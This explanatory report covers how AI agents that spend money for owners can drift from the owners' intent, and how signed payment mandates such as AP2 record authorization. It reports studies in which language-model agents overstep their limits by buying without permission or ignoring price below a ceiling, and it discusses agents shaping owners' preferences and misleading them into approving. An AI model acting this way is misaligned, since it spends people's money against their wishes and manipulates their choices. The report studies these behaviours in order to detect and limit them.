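# Detecting divergence between owners' intent and AI agents' spending

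## How spending is delegated to software and where it can go wrong

Delegated spending means letting software buy, sell, bid or invest with a person's or an organization's money. A program may reorder a household's groceries, bid for advertising space for a shoe shop, change the prices in an online store several times an hour or move savings between shares and bonds. Computers have done some of this for decades. Newer software can take a request in ordinary language, work out what to buy and pay for it.

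The *owner* is the person or organization whose money the software spends and whose goals it should serve. The *agent* is the software that chooses and carries out the transactions, whether or not it uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Over months, an agent can come to use the money in ways the owner would not have chosen, even while staying within every limit the owner set. *Drift* is a lasting, often growing gap of this kind between what the owner wants and what the agent does with the money.

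### Four kinds of delegated spending

Shopping agents are the most recent arrival, and some of the tools they use are only weeks old as of December 2026. The owner describes something to buy, and the agent searches shops, compares products and, if it has a way to pay, places the order. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on November 13, describes a tool that lets agents pay without access to the owner's card details. At first only American subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan can use it, and every purchase needs a security check, so a person still approves each order. OpenAI expects this to loosen, with owners eventually delegating purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

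Estimates of how widespread AI shopping is depend on whether they count research, site visits or sales. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, which draws on early 2026 surveys in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, found that nearly half of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. AI traffic to retail sites is growing fast from a low base. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) put the yearly rise for American sites at 91%, while the journalist Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cited an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Not all of these visits lead to purchases, and the chief executive of Target, a large American retailer, told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for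 only a small amount of its sales.

Fully autonomous shopping exists in late 2026 but is a small part of retail, partly because people are reluctant to let software pay for them. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,065 American consumers in which 72% had used an AI assistant but 23% trusted generative AI to handle their payments. That share rose to 61% when the question named Visa, which commissioned the survey and sells payment services. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. The paper also reports a study in which fifteen people played the owner and judged simulated purchases. When the item suited the shopper, was normally priced, in stock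 and returnable, they still withheld permission to buy without asking in 37 of 63 judgments. Some shops are reluctant too. Amazon blocks outside agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

Automated bidding for online advertisements is, by contrast, routine. When someone types a search or opens a web page, an auction decides which advertisement appears. Advertisers once had to submit a bid for each collection of keywords. Now they can state a goal and some limits, and a bidding agent computes a separate bid for each auction as it happens. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, describe strong adoption and call the method a critical tool for many advertisers. In a common version, write vⱼ for the predicted value of winning auction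 j, xⱼ for whether the agent wins it (1 or 0) and pⱼ for what the advertiser pays. The agent then tries to

maximize Σ xⱼvⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼ ≤ B and Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ Σ pⱼ,

where B is the budget and τ is the least value the advertiser will accept per dollar spent.

The value v is usually based on a *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in such as completed contact forms, rather than on the profit the advertiser cares about. Cost appears only in the limits, not in the goal, so the agent keeps buying until it hits one of the limits, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out, unless further spending would bring in nothing more. In practice, B can therefore work as a spending target, even though the advertiser may think of it as a ceiling.

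Sellers use repricing software to track competitors' prices, stock and demand and to change their own prices in response, often under a simple rule such as "one cent below the cheapest rival, but never under $14". Sellers on large online marketplaces were using it long before language models arrived. A bad pricing decision costs the owner money because goods sell too cheaply or customers go elsewhere. Some companies would go further and let AI agents negotiate prices. In a survey that Visa published in April 2026, 53% of American businesses said they would do so, though the figure doesn't show how many already do.

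Trading and investing agents buy and sell securities. Banks and funds use programs that split a large order into many small ones so that it does not push the price up. Robo-advisers keep a customer's savings at an agreed mix of shares and bonds, and trade when the mix drifts. Both are long established. Language-model agents that pick investments for individuals are much newer, and it is unclear how much money they control.

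### One purchase from wish to reaction

Suppose a household is running out of coffee and wants a decent dark roast at about the usual price, but not the bitter brand it bought last month. Someone types "keep us stocked with good coffee, nothing fancy" into the agent, leaving out the roast, the usual price and the brand to avoid. Software then turns the sentence into limits that a computer can check, such as groceries only, at most $30 per purchase, until the end of the year. If the owner signs these limits digitally, they form a *mandate*, a record of what the agent may buy or pay.

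The agent searches, opens product pages, ranks the candidates and picks one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes a fixed order for payment in ChatGPT Wallet. The owner reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network supplies a token, a substitute card number, so that neither the shop nor the agent receives the real one. The shop ships the coffee and controls returns. The household may drink the coffee contentedly, be dissatisfied but do nothing, return it, or dispute the payment through its bank, which may reverse the payment (a *chargeback*).

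Each step can leave evidence, but in different hands:

| Step | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Usually nothing beyond memory | The household |
| Instruction | The text of the request and its date | The company that runs the agent; the owner, in the chat history |
| Limits | Settings or a signed mandate | The company that runs the agent or the wallet |
| Choice | Searches, pages opened, candidates compared | The company that runs the agent; each shop, for visits to its own site |
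| Payment | Approval, token, amount, time, name of the shop | Wallet provider, payment network, bank and shop |
| Delivery | Itemized invoice, tracking data | Shop and carrier; the owner has the goods |
| Reaction | Returns, complaints, disputes, changed instructions, or nothing | Shop, bank or agent company, depending on where the owner turns |

The bank typically has only the amount and the shop's name, so $25 for coffee that costs $20 elsewhere looks like any other grocery payment. The shop has the order but may know nothing of the request behind it. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that retailers cannot even tie visits by AI agents to sales. The company that runs the agent is in the best position to compare the request, the limits and the options the agent rejected, but it would be checking its own product. What the owner actually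 wanted, which the request, order and payment should all match, is the least well recorded. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the owner was satisfied, because a household that never looked at the bill wouldn't complain either.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have studied this difficulty between people for decades as the *principal-agent problem*. It arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. For example, a homeowner who pays a builder by the day cannot easily tell slow work from a hard job. The homeowner can hire an inspector or agree on a fixed price for the finished kitchen. But inspection costs money, and a fixed price gives the builder a reason to cut corners in ways nobody will notice for years. Some gap usually remains between what the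 principal wants and gets, because closing it entirely would cost more than it saves.

A software agent's spending can diverge from its owner's intent even though the agent has no pay or leisure of its own to protect. The cause may be an instruction that left something out, a proxy metric, or the interests of the company that supplies the agent. As Aggarwal and colleagues note, an advertising platform may own the system that bids for the advertiser. The platform also earns money from the ads that the system buys. Retailers' own shopping assistants raise a similar concern. According to Wahba, Walmart reported in 2026 that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than its average customer. This could be because people with long shopping lists are more likely to use Sparky, because Sparky finds things shoppers are glad to have, or because it serves Walmart better than the shopper.

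### Errors, fraud and drift

Many bad purchases are single errors. Visa (2026) measured how often AI models make them by having each of 22 models, from 12 laboratories, try 15 shopping tasks three times. The model had to draw out a customer's needs in conversation, then choose a suitable product or decline to buy if nothing fitted. The models passed 57.2% of runs. Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, or nearly a quarter of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since a run also failed if the model had not uncovered every requirement. The failures were erratic, and models passed all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time.

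Errors of this sort are often easy to notice. An owner whose new television does not work with the family's games console will probably find out on the first evening. It is harder to decide who should bear the loss. In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, Kahn (2026) reported on a June panel at which Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects financial data, said there were no standards for liability when an agent buys something its user did not intend. Another panelist, Matt Maher, expected customers to blame the shop regardless. Maher said that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and demand a refund.

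Fraud differs in that an outsider takes the money. Norman Menz, who runs the cybersecurity company Flare, told the same panel to expect criminals to hijack people's legitimate agents and to set up their own with stolen identities and card details. Fraud can involve small amounts taken over a long time, but it involves deception and often a payment that the owner can identify as unauthorized.

Drift may contain no such payment. The owner authorized every purchase, the goods arrived, and each price was plausible, so the problem shows only in the sequence of purchases. The line between drift and error or deception is not always clear. If an agent buys scented detergent once for a household that asked for unscented, that is an error, but if it does so every month, that is drift. A seller might also cause drift through deception, by doctoring its product pages so that agents slightly favor it.

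### A household that slowly overpays

In an invented example, a household's agent makes ten purchases a week of about $20 each, under a limit of $30 per purchase. The price of a typical purchase rises by ten cents a week, or 0.5% of the original price. After t weeks it is 20 + 0.10t dollars, so it reaches $21 after ten weeks and $25 after fifty. The household gets nothing for the extra money, because the goods are the same and other shops still sell them for $20.

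With ten purchases a week, the overpayment in week t is t dollars. It rises from $1 on a bill of $201 in the first week to $50 on a bill of $250 in the fiftieth. Over the fifty weeks it totals 1 + 2 + … + 50 = $1,275, on goods that should have cost $10,000. The spending limit does not help, because a typical purchase does not reach $30 until week 100, by which time the household has overpaid by $5,050.

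There is experimental evidence for part of this behavior. Shimizu and colleagues gave sixteen language models simulated purchases with an explicit price ceiling, and varied the price from 12% to 90% of that ceiling. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought 91% to 99% of the time, with no reliable decline as the price rose. At 120% of the ceiling, they almost never bought. Under more cautious instructions, they bought less often as the price neared the ceiling.

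The experiment used single decisions about written product descriptions. It is evidence that agents can be indifferent to price below a limit, but it did not test whether the prices they pay rise over time. A rise would need another cause, such as a seller that adds a few cents each time the agent accepts, or a gradual shift toward more expensive brands that are no better. A $30 limit on $20 goods leaves room for both. The arithmetic also assumes that the household wants the same goods at the lowest price for all fifty weeks, while most owners' wants are more complicated and change more.

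## What counts as drift when the owner's wishes are vague or changing

In the example of the household that slowly overpays, the drift was easy to identify because other shops still sold the same goods for $20. With most instructions, whether spending has drifted is easier to dispute. For example, "Keep us in good coffee, nothing too expensive" doesn't specify a roast, brand or price, and whoever wrote it may not have had a price in mind.

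Suppose the agent bought a $20 bag of dark roast in January and buys a $25 bag of medium roast in December. The dark roast is still on sale, though a poor harvest has raised its price to $22. Before paying, the agent showed the household the new bag, described as "highly rated", and someone tapped "approve" without knowing that the old one was still available. Had the household seen both, it would have taken the dark roast. The verdict on the December bag depends on the reference point:

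| Reference point | What the purchase is compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The text of the instruction | No clear breach, since $25 may or may not be "too expensive" |
| Informed choice | What the household would have chosen with the same information | Wrong roast, $3 too much |
| Approval | The household's reaction on seeing the purchase | Nothing wrong |
| Past behavior | What the agent used to buy | Different roast, $5 more |

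One such bag is at most an error, but a year of them could be drift. Informed choice is the best test for drift because it comes closest to what the owner wants. It is also the hardest to observe, because a household that made its own informed choice every time would gain little from having an agent. The household could occasionally choose a coffee before seeing the agent's pick. That choice would be an *independent benchmark*, a choice or price that someone establishes without the agent's help.

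Past behavior is the easiest to check because that requires only a purchase history. The agent's earlier purchases serve as a *baseline*, which a person or a monitoring system treats as normal. But comparing new purchases with the baseline cannot reveal an agent that was wrong from the start, and it produces a false alarm when the agent correctly follows a change in the household's taste.

### Why the wording leaves gaps

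Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. If a contract promises 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the parties probably don't intend payment for rotten peas, or delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the contract states neither exception. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, writing it all down takes effort, and some of what matters is hard to describe or verify. They may also leave a gap on purpose, to fill once they know more. The coffee instruction could be incomplete for all of these reasons.

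More precise wording can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from economics that strong rewards for measurable work can pull effort away from work that is harder to measure, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. An agent told to minimize the price of coffee may buy stale beans. Machine-readable limits have a different weakness, because they describe what an agent may do, not what the owner wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep the two separate.

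Custom and law fill many of the gaps in agreements between people. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because he expects to be blamed or billed if he breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms. Training now gives language models much of this general knowledge, such as that vases shouldn't be broken, but not what a particular household considers too expensive.

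### What an agent has authority to do

Courts have long had to decide what vague instructions allow. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, gives an agent *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. Under the rule for interpreting instructions, reproduced in Open Casebook's free law textbook *Agency* (2025), a phrase means what the agent knows the principal means by it. If the agent doesn't know, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean in context. Authority extends to whatever the task requires, so someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense.

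If the household complained in March that $24 was too much, a human shopper would know what "too expensive" meant. Buying the $25 bag in December would then exceed the shopper's authority, even though the written instruction never changed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, treats authority as something an agent must keep interpreting, and applies the same standard to AI agents. A software agent could meet it only if it kept the March complaint and took it into account.

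An agent can drift from its owner's wishes while acting within its authority. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who must get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had authority, given the urgency and the lack of other directions. But a firm that overpaid by $75 every working day would lose almost $19,000 a year. The agent's duty of loyalty, which requires it to act for the principal's benefit, fits this problem better, but Desai and Riedl find no equivalent in current computer science. They use agency law as a specification of what software should achieve, not as rules that apply to it directly.

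The Restatement also covers changing wishes. Authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A sensible shopper would stop and ask if coffee doubled in price overnight, but when the price rises by ten cents a week, no single increase is an obvious reason to ask.

### How much approval proves

A principal can also accept an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call *ratification*. According to the American Law Institute, the act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorized. DeMott's *Ratification* adds that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to the specific act. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, likewise requires the principal to decide consciously and with full knowledge. By these standards, the household's tap on "approve"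 is weak evidence of ratification, because nobody told the household that its usual coffee was available for $3 less.

Silence is harder to interpret. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, explains that silence alone does not show consent, but that keeping the benefit of a deal can, and the household drank the coffee. Even then, the principal may not have known the details. DeMott also quotes a Restatement comment that a principal's acceptance of similar past acts is relevant to what the agent may reasonably do next. This could help legitimize slow drift, since each small increase the household accepts makes the next one look more reasonable. But the comment applies only if the principal knew of the earlier acts, so a household that never looked at its bills has not accepted anything in this sense.

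Experiments suggest that people often approve things they did not ask for. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues found that when an agent wrongly presented data as necessary for a task, users shared it 78.2% of the time. The study covered personal data, not purchases, but a shopping agent also decides how to describe the options.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people could protect themselves by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action, and another decided only on those an AI model flagged. The remaining 35 participants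 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money.

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether they would want an assistant to do various things. In 56 cases, participants later had to decide on a type of action to which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24 of them.

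People may have made these reversals for good reasons after seeing a real offer with a price and a purpose, or they may have gone along with whatever appeared on the screen. Yan's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and no real money was at stake. In either case, a log full of approvals is poor evidence that an agent is doing what its owner wanted at the outset. The log would be better evidence if each request for approval also showed the main alternatives and their prices.

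### When the agent changes what the owner wants

The household may also come to prefer the medium roast because the agent keeps buying it. The household's approval would then be sincere and well informed, but the agent would have partly caused it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and help her order some. It is not obvious which instruction the assistant should follow.

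In simplified form, let θₜ stand for the owner's wants at time t, and let R_θ(a) be the value that someone with wants θ places on action a. If aₜ is what the agent does at time t and H is the end of the period, one can score the agent's conduct by the owner's

- initial wants, Σ R_θ₀(aₜ)
- current wants at each moment, Σ R_θₜ(aₜ)
- final wants, Σ R_θH(aₜ).

Suppose the household at first rates each bag of the $25 coffee at −2 and each bag of the dark roast at 0. After three bags, it is used to the expensive coffee and rates each later bag at +1. Over ten bags, the expensive coffee scores −20 by the household's initial wants, 3 × (−2) + 7 × 1 = +1 by its wants at the time of each bag, and +10 by its final wants. An agent that maximizes either of the last two scores will do better by changing the household's taste than by respecting it.

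Always following the owner's initial wants could hold people to preferences they have sensibly outgrown, and Carroll and colleagues show that it can even reward an agent for changing what they want. They compare eight possible standards and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious standard permits only conduct that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no agent. Under that standard, the agent could never introduce the household to a coffee they would dislike now but love in a month.

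Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's wants develop with the agent to how they would have developed without it. A single household can't run this comparison on itself. A company with many customers could approximate it by giving some households agents that choose differently, but would have little incentive to do so if the influence were profitable.

### Predicting what an owner would allow

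An agent might estimate an owner's wishes from a sample of the owner's decisions. Shimizu and colleagues, whose simulated purchases showed that price had little effect on models' choices below a ceiling, also tested whether a program could learn when a person would let an agent buy without asking. They built cases about clothes and hotel rooms using real customer reviews. Each set of cases began with a suitable, well-described and normally priced item that the shopper could return or cancel. They then changed one feature at a time, and occasionally two, such as making the sale final or removing information about something the shopper cared about. Fifteen annotators judged 270 cases, with four or five people usually judging each one. They chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically.

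All sixteen AI models often went further than people allowed. Under a prompt that told them to complete the purchase, they bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where an annotator had not permitted an automatic purchase. They bought 89% of the time when the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste. They bought less often when the product information was missing or contradictory, but in 60% of those purchases the model had already flagged the problem in its own report. They held back from final sales 92% of the time under the most cautious instruction for buying clothes, but only 17% of the time under the most permissive.

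Any two annotators gave the same answer about final sales 71% of the time, but when only the price varied they agreed just 39% of the time, about what chance would produce. An agent therefore has to learn what "nothing too expensive" means from its owner, because people don't share a standard it could look up.

A simple statistical model did learn some of these differences. After training on 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments, it predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases with a median accuracy of 79%, ranging from 61% to 93% across people. In a related comparison, a personal model was right 82% of the time, a useful but modest gain over the 68% achieved by always guessing the person's most common answer. The gain did not carry over from one kind of purchase to another. For the one annotator who judged every case, a model predicting which of three answers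 they would give was right 83% to 91% of the time when trained and tested within clothes or within hotels, but only about 31% when trained on one category and tested on the other.

The main limitation is that the annotators played a shopper described in a written profile and never spent their own money. Two of the fifteen later co-authored the paper, though leaving them out did not change the main conclusions. Nobody judged the same case on different days, so the results don't show whether a personal limit was stable or reflected a passing mood. Without a measure of that day-to-day variation, it is hard to tell whether a household's wishes have changed. Permission also differs from preference, since the household might allow the $25 bag but prefer the $22 one.

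### Separating the causes of a change

When an agent's purchases change, the remedy depends on the cause. If a household's coffee costs $5 more in December than in January, the cause could be prices or supply, the agent, a change in what the household wants, or limits that poorly reflect its wishes.

Price changes are the easiest to check. The same dark roast now costs $22 instead of $20, so $2 of the increase would have occurred even if the agent had kept buying the same coffee. The household could confirm this by comparing prices for the same bag at several shops on both dates. If the bag had been discontinued, the household would have to compare substitutes, and its estimate of how much of the increase came from prices would be less exact.

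The other $3 comes from choosing a different coffee. Someone could test whether the agent changed by giving January's version and December's version the same request and the same December product pages. If only the newer version picks the medium roast, the agent has changed, perhaps through a software update or what it has stored about the household. If both pick it, the cause is more likely a change in the shops, such as a new product or a rewritten description. Changing one feature of the page at a time, as Shimizu and colleagues did, could then show which feature matters. Each test needs many repetitions, because models often give inconsistent results when they repeat the same shopping task. Comparing the versions also requires the old one, which the company may have retired.

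The household could test whether its tastes have changed by choosing between the dark roast at $22 and the medium roast at $25 without knowing which one the agent picked. Any coffee the household buys without the agent is further evidence. If the household now prefers the medium roast even at the higher price, the agent's choice fits what the household currently wants, though the agent may have helped create that preference.

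A poor translation should be detectable from the first day. In January, the household could have reviewed a few hypothetical purchases within its limits. If it had rejected a $29 bag under the $30 limit, the limit was too loose before anything else changed. Asking the household in December what it would have accepted in January is a poor substitute for this test, because it may misremember or want different things by then. The causes can also combine. The loose limit did no harm while the agent was buying $20 coffee, but it didn't prevent the move to $25. The most useful records to keep from the start are the request, the household's answers to a few test cases, the product pages and the version of the agent.

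## Signed mandates as a record of what the owner authorized

When an owner and the company behind an agent disagree about a purchase, a signed mandate can settle part of the dispute. It carries a digital signature, a number that a program computes from the mandate's text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text, because changing a single character makes the check fail.

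Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a public set of rules for how agents, shops and payment companies create and check mandates. Version 0.1, released in 2025, dealt mainly with purchases that the owner approves on the spot. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, dates version 0.2 to April 2026 and notes that it added purchases made while the owner is away. Version 0.1 had Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, and some software, such as the code library in Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, uses those terms. Version 0.2 has a *Checkout Mandate* for what the agent buys and a *Payment Mandate* for how it pays. Either can be *open*, setting limits in advance, or *closed*, approving one finished order.

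### One order, from basket to receipt

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. If a household buys coffee, its agent is the shopping agent and the coffee shop is the merchant. The credential provider is the wallet holding the household's card details, and the merchant payment processor collects the money for the shop. The trusted surface is the screen where the household reads and approves a mandate. One company may play several or all of these roles. A language model may run any role except the trusted surface, but ordinary, predictable code must do the checking.

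With the household present, a $20 order goes through these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed order with the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that order.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the household, which approves them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and releases a payment credential.
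5. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the order it signed, then has its processor collect the money.
6. The shop issues a Checkout Receipt and the processor issues a Payment Receipt. Each gives the outcome and the time, and identifies the mandate it answers.

A *hash* ties the documents together. This is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a document, and any change to the document produces a different one. If O is the order that the shop signed and H is the hash function, both closed mandates contain the same value,

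h = H(O).

If the shop later claimed that the coffee had cost $21, the hash of the altered order would match neither mandate. Storing h in the wallet doesn't reveal what the household bought, since nobody can work backward from a hash to the order. Someone could still guess a common order, compute its hash and compare. AP2 prevents this by requiring shops to use a kind of signature that includes a random element, so even identical baskets produce different hashes.

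In a dispute, the investigator recomputes the hash from the order and compares it with the value in both mandates. They also check the signatures and any limits, and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the documents can serve as evidence of what the owner and each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify how a bank should use that evidence, and who bears the loss is a separate question.

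### Buying while the owner is away

The household won't be there to approve the finished order, so it signs open mandates before leaving. These contain the limits and the agent's public key, which prevents a different agent from using them. When the agent finds an order that fits, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The shop then checks the order against the limits in the open Checkout Mandate, and the wallet checks the payment against the limits in the open Payment Mandate. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

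The AP2 documents *Checkout Mandate* and *Payment Mandate* share a worked example. The owner authorizes the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199. Every check passes, but nothing in the documents shows whether $199 was a good price.

The two flows therefore produce different evidence of consent. An owner who is present approves a specific coffee at a specific price, while an absent owner approves only a range, so the sole evidence of consent to a $25 bag in December may be a $30 limit set in January. Signed mandates also add more when the owner is absent because, according to AP2, a traditional online checkout can often serve the same purpose if the owner sees the finished order.

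### Verifiable Intent and the limits an owner can sign

Mastercard and Google introduced a related design, Verifiable Intent, on March 5, 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the cardholder's instructions and what happened between the agent and the shop. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, AP2 and Verifiable Intent are complementary. AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes how others verify it. Verifiable Intent can also work without AP2.

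Both use *selective disclosure*, which lets a company check part of a signed document without seeing the rest. Suppose the household approves five coffee shops. The signed document replaces each shop's name with a hash of the name and some random characters, which are added to prevent guessing. The agent reveals one name and its random characters to the shop it is buying from. The shop recomputes the hash, finds it in the signed document and knows that the household approved it, without learning the names of the other four.

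The same basic types of limit appear in AP2 and in the list that Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, a proposed extension, give for Mastercard and Google's design. Under AP2's rules, they work as follows:

| Limit | What the checker compares | Needs earlier purchases? |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | The shop with a list of approved shops | No |
| Items | Product codes and quantities with a list | No |
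| Payees | The recipient of the money with a list | No |
| Amount | One payment with a minimum and a maximum | No |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate with a total | Yes |
| Recurrence | The time since the last payment, and optionally the number of payments | Yes |

AP2 also has limits on dates and on which card the agent may use. It has no category limit, such as "groceries only", so the household would have to list shops or product codes. The item list has no prices.

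There is also no type of limit for "good value". AP2 lets developers add types of limit, but they must supply a procedure that a program can follow to evaluate each one. Verifiable Intent requires the software that checks mandates to reject any open mandate containing a type of limit it doesn't recognize. Borthwick and Msebenzi explain that a limit nobody can evaluate would leave the agent's authority unbounded. A vague wish therefore has to be turned into a number or a list before anyone signs the mandate.

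The designs are new, and some details are unsettled. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If one program wrote a $30 limit as 3000 and another read that as dollars, the agent could spend $3,000. Verifiable Intent's developers were still making changes on April 20, according to a mirror of its code page, Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026). Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group is developing standards for payments by agents.

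There is little evidence of real use. In March, Fourez wrote that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the coming months. It is unclear how many live purchases, if any, carry such a record. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

### What a valid record leaves unproved

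A complete set of AP2 documents is strong evidence about a transaction. The shop can't plausibly deny that it offered the order at that price, and nobody can quietly raise the limits afterward or attach the payment to another order. The documents are much weaker evidence of what the owner wanted. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent.

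One reason is that the agent drafts the mandate. AP2 has it do so after working out what the owner wants, but doesn't specify how. The mandates have no standard field for the owner's original sentence, so if the agent turned "nothing too expensive" into $30, the signed record would contain the $30 but not the owner's words. Someone investigating in December couldn't tell whether the household had chosen that figure or had tapped "approve" on the agent's suggestion.

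AP2 lets a shop or wallet accept either a signature made with the user's own credential or one from a trusted agent provider, so the signature may not be the household's. In the sneaker example, the key on the open mandates is labeled as an agent provider's. An approval signed by a provider is only as reliable as that provider, which may also have built the agent whose purchase is in dispute.

The evidence is also spread across several parties. AP2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate in a dispute. For the Payment Mandate, it lists the shopping agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The shopping agent is the only party on both lists, and the owner isn't on either. To find out what its customer bought, a bank would need the order from the merchant or the shopping agent.

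AP2 suggests that a bank could one day use the shared hash to look up and request the Checkout Mandate automatically, which it says would be very useful. But version 0.2 includes no method for doing this and doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records. A missing document may be only an inconvenience when a single order is disputed, but an owner who suspects drift needs a year of order records from many shops, some of which may have deleted theirs.

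Even a full set of documents would omit the coffees the agent considered and rejected, but the signed orders do contain reliable prices. If the same bag appears at $20 in January and $25 in December, the shop's signatures prove the increase.

### A year of purchases that pass every check

Suppose the household whose prices rise by ten cents a week had signed open mandates in January. The mandates allow the agent to buy from a list of shops, at most $30 at a time, until the end of the year. A recurrence limit of once a day would be too strict for ten purchases a week, so the household chooses "on demand". By week 50, a typical purchase costs $25, but all 500 purchases have passed because the shop is on the list, each payment is under the limit, the mandates haven't expired, and the signatures are valid.

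The checks miss the 25% rise because they compare each purchase with fixed limits, not with what the agent used to pay. Tighter limits would stop the agent sooner. If all ten purchases in a week cost the same, the arithmetic is:

| Signed limit | When it first blocks a purchase | Overpaid by then |
|---|---|---|
| $30 per purchase | Week 101 | $5,050 |
| $10,000 for fifty weeks | Week 45 | $1,026 |
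| $22 per purchase | Week 21 | $210 |
| $210 per week | Week 11 | $65 |

A cumulative budget limits the total loss from slow drift but gives little early warning. The $10,000 budget is exactly what the goods should cost over fifty weeks, yet it doesn't stop the agent until week 45. After T weeks, the household has spent 200T + T(T + 1)/2 dollars. That comes to $9,790 after 44 weeks, and the ninth purchase in week 45 takes the total past $10,000. By then, the household has overpaid about four-fifths of the $1,275 it would have overpaid by week 50.

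A weekly budget works much sooner because unspent allowance doesn't carry over from previous weeks. AP2's budget limit has no weekly reset, though, so the household would need a new mandate each week. That fits the advice to keep mandates short-lived, but the budget could then drift from one mandate to the next, because the agent drafts each one. If the agent always proposed a budget 5% above last week's bill, the limit would rise faster than prices and never block anything. The household itself would have to keep the budget at $210.

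Tight limits also block purchases that the household wants. A $210 budget leaves 5% to spare, which a weekend with guests could easily use up. The $22 limit would work only if every purchase cost about $20, but a household may buy bread for $6 and olive oil for $28. The household could cap the price of coffee alone, but it would need separate mandates for coffee because AP2's item lists contain no prices.

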